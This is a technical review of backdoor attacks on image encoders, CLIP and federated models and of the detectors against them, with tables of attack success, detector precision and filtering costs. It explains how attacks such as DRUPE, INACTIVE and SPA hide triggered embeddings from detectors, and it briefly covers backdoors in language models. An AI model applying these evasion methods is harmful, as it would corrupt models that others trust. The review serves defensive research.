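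INACTIVE (CVPR 2025) is designed to use a trigger that people can't see but that differs from the colour changes used in self-supervised training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain why this difference matters in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*. If an encoder gives all altered copies of an image the same embedding, a trigger that is one of those alterations can't change the embedding. Their theorem assumes a perfectly trained encoder, but older invisible triggers did work poorly in their tests, with average success rates of 11–29%, compared with 99.1% for INACTIVE.

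The table shows the share of inputs that Beatrix flagged for each dataset used to train an encoder. AdvEmbed is an older attack on classifiers that Tao and colleagues adapted to encoders.

| Attack | Study | CIFAR-10, triggered | CIFAR-10, clean | STL-10, triggered | STL-10, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | Tao and colleagues | 98.7% | 4.8% | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| AdvEmbed | Tao and colleagues | 0.0% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 4.8% |
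| DRUPE | Tao and colleagues | 8.0% | 4.7% | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| BadEncoder | Zhang and colleagues | 99.8% | 4.8% | 91.6% | 4.8% |
| INACTIVE | Zhang and colleagues | 0.0% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 4.8% |

Beatrix is no better than chance against DRUPE and worse than chance against INACTIVE. If INACTIVE's triggered images had scored like clean ones, Beatrix would have flagged about 24 of the 500 on CIFAR-10, but it flagged none. The clean and triggered scores overlap heavily, so a low score doesn't show that an individual input is triggered. A large batch with no high scores would still be suspicious, much as EmInspector treats overly typical models as suspicious.

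### Traces that other detectors can find

An attack can evade Beatrix without completely hiding the triggered images. AdvEmbed did so even though its triggered embeddings had an average similarity of 0.98. DECREE, which searches for a small trigger that makes embeddings alike, identified all ten of AdvEmbed's encoders as backdoored but none of DRUPE's.

DRUPE may still leave a weaker trace of the same kind. It pulls each triggered image towards the nearest of a few reference images, so images near the same reference may resemble one another. Tao and colleagues gave DECREE sets of images in which a known share were near the same reference. DECREE identified nine of ten encoders when the share was 80%, but only two when it was 60%.

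They argue that a defender is very unlikely to find such a set by chance. With three equal groups, the probability that 15 random images all belong to the same group is (1/3)¹⁴, or about one in 4.8 million. But their test suggests that it's enough for 80% of the images to share a group. The probability that at least 12 of 15 do is about one in 1,200, so a defender could find such a set by trying many. Trying many sets would also greatly increase the chance of a false alarm on a clean encoder, so this isn't yet a practical detector.

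The embeddings of INACTIVE's triggered images moved away from those of clean images as the attack progressed. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the clean embeddings from the triggered ones, which is large when clean embeddings are common where triggered ones are rare. It rose from 12.8 after 10 epochs to 19.0 after 100. This increase is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that INACTIVE evades DECREE partly by narrowing the gap between clean and triggered embeddings.

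But the rise doesn't prove that the triggered images are easy to detect. Clean images cover many classes, while a successful backdoor groups triggered images in the target class, so the divergence would be large even if they were indistinguishable from clean images of that class.

ASSET caught only 7.1% of INACTIVE's triggered images. This test is less informative because ASSET assumes that less than half of the data is poisoned, and Zhang and colleagues describe a poisoning rate of 100%.

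DEFUSE scored well above chance against DRUPE, perhaps because it also uses the image.

### FTA and SPA in federated learning

Two attacks on federated classifiers trained with labels also make the features of triggered images overlap with those of the target class. One of them, FTA, aims to give each image its own faint trigger that leads the classifier to treat it like the target class. *FTA* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) plotted the last convolutional layer's output with t-SNE. Images with an ordinary square trigger formed a separate group, while images with FTA's triggers overlapped with clean images of the target class.

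SPA aims to match the whole distribution of triggered features to that of the target class. In *SPA*'s t-SNE plots (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attack's triggered images lay well inside the target class's region. When the researchers limited only the size of the trigger's pixel changes, the triggered images gathered at the region's edge.

The tests against defences are better evidence than the t-SNE plots. Zhu and colleagues used a single attacker, which the server selected about ten times. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10. The A3FL attack optimises its trigger but leaves the triggered features separate from the target class.

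| Defence | Ordinary backdoor | A3FL | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| FLAME | 0.3% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 3.5% | 53.9% | 98.3% |

A3FL evades FLAME and Multi-Krum almost as well as SPA does, so mixing the features can't be the main reason SPA evades them. SPA's advantage over A3FL shows up against BackdoorIndicator, which tests for the effects of triggered images that lie outside the normal data.

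FTA also evaded FLAME, with a success rate above 99% on CIFAR-10. These defences examine the clients' models or updates, not triggered images, so the results don't show whether Beatrix or another input detector would detect FTA or SPA. The results also don't directly cover self-supervised encoders, although attacks such as HPE have evaded EmInspector in that setting.

### Does hiding cost the attacker anything?

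The table compares each hidden attack with a more obvious one from the same study. It compares DRUPE and INACTIVE with BadEncoder, and SPA with the ordinary federated backdoor without a defence.

| Hidden attack | Success, conspicuous | Success, hidden | Clean accuracy, conspicuous | Clean accuracy, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRUPE, average of nine tasks | 99.01% | 97.65% | 81.31% | 80.52% |
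| DRUPE, zero-shot CLIP | 99.53% | 91.37% | 92.08% | 90.26% |
| INACTIVE, CLIP | 99.99% | 99.95% | 70.27% | 68.98% |
| SPA without its optimised trigger | 67.03% | 68.05% | 92.21% | 89.22% |
| SPA | 67.03% | 99.91% | 92.21% | 92.55% |

Attackers usually lose little by making poisoned embeddings look clean. The largest loss is for DRUPE on CLIP, where attack success falls by eight percentage points. SPA loses three points of accuracy when it only matches the features, but more than recovers them when it also optimises the trigger.

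Average accuracy can hide losses on individual tasks. Across six tasks, INACTIVE's encoder averaged 73.1%, compared with 73.0% for a clean encoder. But its accuracy was 2.7 points lower on one set of traffic signs and 2.1 points lower on STL-10, while it was higher on house numbers. A defender with a clean encoder for comparison might notice such differences, although ordinary retraining can cause similar ones.

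Ma and colleagues found a much larger trade-off when they attacked Beatrix themselves. On CIFAR-10, they trained a classifier to give triggered images Gram matrices like those of target-class images, and varied the weight λ on this goal.

| λ | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Caught by Beatrix at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92.7% | 98.1% | 87.2% |
| 0.1 | 91.8% | 96.2% | 76.6% |
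| 0.5 | 89.8% | 94.6% | 51.7% |
| 1 | 69.5% | 85.1% | 14.0% |

At λ = 0.5, the attacker already evades Beatrix about half the time, and accuracy is only 2.9 points lower than at λ = 0.05. The paper instead emphasises λ = 1, where accuracy collapses.

Their way of hiding may also do unnecessary damage. It lowers the squared distance between each triggered image and randomly chosen target-class images. Suppose both groups contain the values 0 and 2 in equal numbers. The groups are identical, yet the average squared difference between random pairs is 2. Training can reduce this average further only by removing the natural variety within the groups, which could harm the classifier.

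DRUPE and SPA measure the distance between whole distributions, which is already 0 in this example. When SPA compared individual points instead, the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 88.8% and its accuracy fell by one percentage point. Evading detection therefore probably doesn't generally reduce performance as much as it did in Ma and colleagues' test.

Hidden backdoors can also weaken after the attack. DRUPE's success rate was 96.7% when a user trained only a classifier on top of the encoder, but 48.6% when the user retrained the whole network. Ordinary fine-tuning had less effect, lowering the success rate from 97.2% to 81.2% on another task. Tao and colleagues don't report comparable results for BadEncoder, so hiding the backdoor may not be what caused these drops.

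The trigger can also remain visible. FTA's success rate fell to nearly zero on three of four datasets when the trigger became too faint. A trigger strong enough to work was invisible to people in colour photographs but easy to see in black-and-white pictures of clothes and handwriting.

### A limit for detectors that see only embeddings

If triggered inputs had exactly the same embeddings, in the same proportions, as clean target-class images, no detector could separate the two from single embeddings. More generally, any such detector must satisfy

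$$\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}\le D$$

where TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that any region of embedding space contains. If D is 0.1, a detector that flags 1% of clean target-class images can catch at most 11% of triggered ones.

This limit doesn't depend on any assumption about labels, so it applies to self-supervised encoders. We can't determine D from one detector's failure, because a better detector might succeed. Beatrix's results against DRUPE therefore don't show that the attack has reached the limit. The limit doesn't apply to detectors such as DEFUSE, which also use the image.

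Qi and colleagues' attacks on latent separability provide experimental evidence, not a proof. They rely on labels, so they don't apply directly to self-supervised encoders. DRUPE is a closer equivalent for these encoders, but it assumes the attacker controls training.

### When a backdoor is just another feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions about the data. Suppose that half the Rottweiler photographs in a dataset have a coloured square in the corner. An attacker may have added it, or it may be a logo that a kennel club puts on its photographs. If the files are identical either way, any detector must give the same answer in both cases and will be wrong in one of them.

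The paper is about classifiers, but this argument doesn't depend on labels, so it also applies to data for self-supervised encoders. The near-identical birthday cakes in CC3M are a real example of an accidental backdoor.

A defender can avoid the problem by making an assumption about the clean data or the attack. ASSET, for instance, assumes that its trusted images represent the clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set, and look for the images that support it most. This assumption may suit labelled training better than contrastive learning, where triggers that are too strong fail.

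The argument also matters less to a defender who doesn't care about intent. If a logo makes an encoder place any image among Rottweilers, removing the logo's influence is useful no matter who put it in the training data.

### Undetectable backdoors from cryptography

The cryptographic results assume that the attacker trains the model and that the defender has limited computing power. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two main constructions.

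The first method can add a backdoor to any classifier. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the attacker's secret key. If the signature scheme is secure, a defender who can only query the model can't find any input on which the backdoored model and the clean version differ. A defender who can inspect the weights might still find the part that checks signatures.

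The second construction is undetectable even to a defender who has the weights and the training data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers that define the network's first layer, and the defender could distinguish them from untampered ones only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard. The proof covers classifiers trained on top of fixed random features, which excludes ordinary self-supervised encoders because their training changes every layer. The signature construction would probably extend to encoders, since it works with a model's outputs whatever they represent.

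Neither result covers an attacker who only supplies poisoned data, and neither guarantees that a triggered input will go unnoticed once the attacker sends it. A defender could still compare the model's output on that input with a trusted model's output.

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who changes a function so that it behaves differently on a randomly chosen trigger, and a defender who must recognise the trigger when it arrives. The paper proves that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. It also proves that no fast defence exists for general programs of reasonable size, provided that a strong form of program scrambling is possible. An encoder is a program of this kind, but the proof concerns the worst case and doesn't show that trained encoders are equally hard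 to defend.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that a defender can remove some backdoors without detecting them, using only queries to the model. The method corrects a suspect answer by combining the model's answers to other, randomised inputs. It works only if the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear function or a low-degree polynomial. Nobody has shown that the embeddings of real photographs follow such a pattern.

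## What does detection cost when poison is rare?

Even if an attacker doesn't try to make poisoned embeddings look clean, a detector has to find them among a huge number of clean ones. Suppose a detector catches 95% of poisoned samples and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the detector's AUROC is 0.99. The table shows what it would flag in a million samples.

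| Poisoning rate | Poisoned flagged | Clean flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 of 500,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 1% | 9,500 of 10,000 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 950 of 1,000 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 95 of 100 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

The AUROC is the same in every row because it depends only on how the detector ranks poisoned samples against clean ones. Precision also depends on how many there are of each. With a poisoning rate π, a true positive rate T and a false positive rate F, it is

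$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}$$

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the false positive rate F would have to be about 0.0095%, or 95 false alarms per million clean samples, for half of the flagged samples to be poisoned.

The bottom row is the realistic one for web data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each of ten datasets for less than $60 a year. Tests of detectors are often closer to the top row. For example, in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), about half of the language models used to test a backdoor scanner contained a backdoor.

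A false positive rate of 5% is also fairly typical. *RPP* (2026) tested standard detectors on ten attacks against supervised learning, and activation clustering wrongly flagged between 2.8% and 26.7% of the clean samples.

### Precision on CC3M

Huang and colleagues' outlier scores for CLIP do much better than 5%, but precision can still be very low. The table applies their error rates for DAO, with a ResNet-50 encoder and a threshold that catches 95% of the poison, to the 2.3 million pairs they had from CC3M.

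| Trigger | Poisoning rate | AUROC | Poisoned flagged | Clean flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint overlaid picture | 0.1% | 99.88% | 2,185 | About 700 | 76% |
| Patch | 0.01% | 99.86% | About 219 | About 6,400 | 3.3% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 98.76% | 2,185 | About 99,000 | 2.2% |
| Patch, clean label | 0.07% | 97.06% | About 1,530 | About 263,000 | 0.6% |

The first two AUROCs are almost identical, yet precision differs by a factor of more than 20. The patch data contain a tenth as much poison, and DAO flags nine times as many clean pairs before catching 95% of it. An AUROC this close to 100% barely reflects the small share of clean samples with very high scores, but at these poisoning rates those samples determine the precision.

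### Throwing away a tenth of the data

Low precision matters less if losing the discarded data does little harm. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained CLIP again from scratch on the rest. For the patch attack, this meant discarding about 230,000 pairs to remove about 230 poisoned ones. The table shows five of their nine attacks. Accuracy is for zero-shot classification of clean ImageNet pictures.

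| Trigger | Attack success, unfiltered | Attack success, filtered | Accuracy, unfiltered | Accuracy, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 16.2% |
| Patch, clean label | 95.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 16.7% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 75.9% | 0.6% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Photo colour filter | 78.7% | 9.6% | 16.7% | 16.1% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7% | 15.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% |

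The success rate fell below 1% for seven of the nine attacks. It also fell below 1% for the other two when the researchers added a self-supervised loss on the images during retraining. Some attacks didn't require removing as much as 10%, and removing 1% was enough for the patch.

Accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +0.5 percentage points. The effect was small partly because many of the false alarms were bad data. CC3M lists web addresses, and some now return a placeholder for the missing image, while the old caption stays in the dataset. Training on such pairs doesn't help the model.

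Filtering did, however, lower ImageNet accuracy when Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings. Accuracy fell in all eight cases they tested, by 0.6–2.6 points. The zero-shot results vary too much to show a consistent loss.

An outlier detector is likely to flag rare subjects, and average accuracy can also hide the damage from removing them. Carlini and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier research that careless filtering can erase the experiences of marginalised people. Someone filtering photographs of common objects can probably accept the loss of 230,000 pairs, but a hospital with 500 pictures of a rare disease needs to keep the unusual ones.

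False alarms also do more harm outside dataset cleaning. A detector that screens inputs to a finished model rejects a legitimate request with each false alarm, and EmInspector's false alarms exclude honest clients from a round of federated training.

### What a few missed samples can do

Li and colleagues also retrained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 after applying their DBSCAN filter. Lowering N_min, the minimum number of points in a dense region, from 100 to 30 makes the filter discard more data.

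| Poisoning rate | N_min | Poisoned images missed | Clean images removed | Attack success after retraining | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 17 of 500 | About 5,000 | 13.3% | 80.1% |
| 1% | 100 | About 100 of 500 | About 200 | 43.8% | 81.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 30 of 2,500 | About 4,700 | 19.9% | 77.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 55 of 2,500 | About 190 | 59.8% | 78.1% |

At a 5% poisoning rate, the looser filter removed 97.8% of the poison, and the attack still succeeded 59.8% of the time. The more aggressive filter removed 98.8%, and the attack succeeded 19.9% of the time. It caught 25 more poisoned images than the looser filter but also discarded about 4,500 more clean ones, or 180 for each extra poisoned image. Removing these additional images cut the attack's success rate by two thirds and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

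The number of missed poisoned images doesn't fully predict the strength of the backdoor. Fifty-five missed images left a stronger backdoor than about 100 did at the lower poisoning rate. Chance differences between training runs could explain this, or the 55 images may have been especially effective.

In Huang and colleagues' clean-label result, the poisoned pairs left after filtering did no harm. Catching 95% of the poison requires flagging 11.45% of the clean pairs, so a filter that removes only 10% of the data must miss more than 80 poisoned pairs. Even so, the attack's success rate was 0.0%. A defender therefore can't assume that a given number of missed samples is safe or dangerous for every model and trigger.

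Still, the number of poisoned samples is usually a better guide than their percentage. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, 75 poisoned pairs were about as effective as 300 until the dataset reached a million pairs, when the additional clean data began to weaken the attack. The number also matters in language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text. *SilentCall* (2026) trained a language-model agent 161 times with different mixtures of data. No backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000.

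This makes a fixed detection rate less reassuring. If 300 poisoned pairs are enough to plant a backdoor and a filter catches 95% of the poison, an attacker who inserts 6,000 pairs can expect 300 to survive. Those 6,000 pairs would be only 0.2% of a dataset of 3 million.

Pruning can help after a filter has missed too many poisoned samples. When Li and colleagues pruned the encoder with a 43.8% attack success rate, the rate fell to 12.6%, and accuracy fell from 81.8% to 79.6%. But pruning an encoder trained on the unfiltered data gave a 14.3% attack success rate and 80.4% accuracy, so the filter contributed very little.

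### The birthday-cake backdoor

Huang and colleagues found the accidental birthday-cake backdoor by running their detector on CC3M without adding any poison. The 798 near-identical pictures, about 0.03% of the dataset, all show a cake with number-shaped candles and have the same caption. A deliberate attack on CLIP can succeed with fewer pictures, so they suspected that the cake had become a trigger.

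To test this, they searched for a pattern that would give any picture an embedding like that of the cake caption:

1. Start with one of the cake images as the pattern, and a mask that determines where the pattern covers another picture.
2. Paste the pattern onto ordinary images and compare their embeddings with the caption's.
3. Adjust the pattern and the mask to bring the embeddings closer, while keeping the mask small and both of them smooth.
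4. Repeat for 250 steps, then paste the result onto ImageNet test images and count how many the model matches to the cake caption.

The recovered pattern succeeded on 92.38% of test images with their own CC3M model. When they repeated the search on a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, the pattern succeeded on 98.92%. That model was trained on CC12M, a larger collection of captioned web images, so CC12M presumably contains similar cakes.

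A search like this can also find patterns that fool a model without any backdoor. As a check, Huang and colleagues ran it twice with a caption about a great white shark, and the patterns succeeded on only 45.37% and 13.09% of images. This supports their explanation, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the shark searches started from random noise while the cake search started from a cake. Training a model without the 798 images and repeating the search would be a more direct test.

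### A flag without an attacker

If nobody has poisoned the data, every flagged sample is a false alarm by the usual definition. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) includes tests on unpoisoned data for this reason. Precision on such data is zero if a detector flags anything, so the false positive rate is the useful measure. On clean CIFAR-10, the number of false alarms varied with the random seed, and the cause is still unknown.

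The cakes show why the usual definition can be misleading. They count as clean data because no attacker added them, but someone who discovered the pattern could exploit the model much as if they had planted it. Khaddaj and colleagues give similar examples from labelled training. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label the whole picture "tennis ball", and adding antlers to other CIFAR-10 images makes a classifier more likely to label them "deer". Removing every picture of antlers would be a poor remedy, because antlers help to identify deer. The cakes are easier to deal with, because keeping one copy instead of 798 loses almost nothing.

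A flag is therefore a reason to inspect a sample, but evidence of an attack has to come from elsewhere, such as the history of the data. Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks by searching for web domains that had changed owners and now returned different images. They found one among the CC3M domains with more than ten images. Its new owner, a domain squatter, returned an advertisement for every image request. When they checked for exact file matches instead of visual similarity, they found two more domains with changed images, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had re-encoded the pictures.

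They found no matching domain in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, although 183 million of its images had changed by August 2022. They inspected a few thousand of the affected domains and none looked malicious. The search covered only one way of poisoning a dataset and ended in 2022, so it can't rule out other or later attacks. The closest thing here to a backdoor found in a public system was in the OpenCLIP model, and it seems to have been accidental.

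### Setting a threshold without known poison

The simplest rule is to remove a fixed share of the data, as Huang and colleagues did. They suggest adjusting the share to balance accuracy against security. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only accuracy, because measuring attack success requires triggered images. A sensible approach is to remove as much data as possible without losing too much accuracy, since in both retraining studies discarding a few more clean samples did less harm than missing a few poisoned ones.

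Another option is to choose a false positive rate and set the threshold using data known to be clean. A detector in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses 50 clean prompts to aim for a rate of 5%. On other clean prompts, the actual rate was 5.2–7.6% across eight test settings.

Setting a detection threshold from clean data takes many samples when poison is rare. If a defender sets the threshold at the highest score among N clean samples, a new clean sample has on average a 1 in N + 1 chance of exceeding it. With 50 samples, that false positive rate is about 2%, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 10,000 samples.

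The clean samples must also resemble the data under test. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) set a threshold from clean language models and checked six other clean models against it. It wrongly flagged two, which had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the measurements removed both false alarms, but the researchers found the problem only because they tested a different training recipe. A threshold set on sharp product photographs could similarly flag clean holiday pictures because they are blurry.

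Li and colleagues' method of looking for a bend in the distance curve needs no clean data, but the defender still has to guess N_min.

### The computing bill

Huang and colleagues scored CC3M in 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, or one GPU-hour. Training the CLIP model that produced the embeddings took about 100 GPU-hours, and retraining after filtering took about 100 more. The detector therefore used about 0.5% of the total compute. For a developer who planned to train only one model, nearly all the extra compute goes to training the second.

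Scoring takes little compute because the method compares each image with a random batch of 2,048 pairs rather than all 2.3 million, which would take about 1,100 times as many comparisons. OPTICS, which searches the whole dataset, took 1.5 hours for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. In the worst case, its running time grows with the square of the number of images, so CC3M would take more than four months on the same machine.

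Training on CC12M took about 400 GPU-hours per model. For most triggers, detection worked about as well on CC12M as on CC3M. However, on RedCaps, a collection of about 12 million image-text pairs from Reddit, SLOF's AUROC for the ordinary patch fell from 99.86% to 93.74%. Huang and colleagues tested filtering and retraining only on CC3M, so it is unclear whether discarding 10% would be as effective or as harmless on larger datasets.

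If compute time grows in proportion to the data, LAION-400M would need about 180 GPU-hours for scoring and 18,000 for each round of training. The poison could also be much rarer. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 poisoned images to LAION-400M, a rate of 0.00025%, to make a CLIP model misclassify one chosen picture, and this worked 60% of the time. A filter that removed the top-scoring 10% would discard about 41 million images to catch at most 1,000 poisoned ones.
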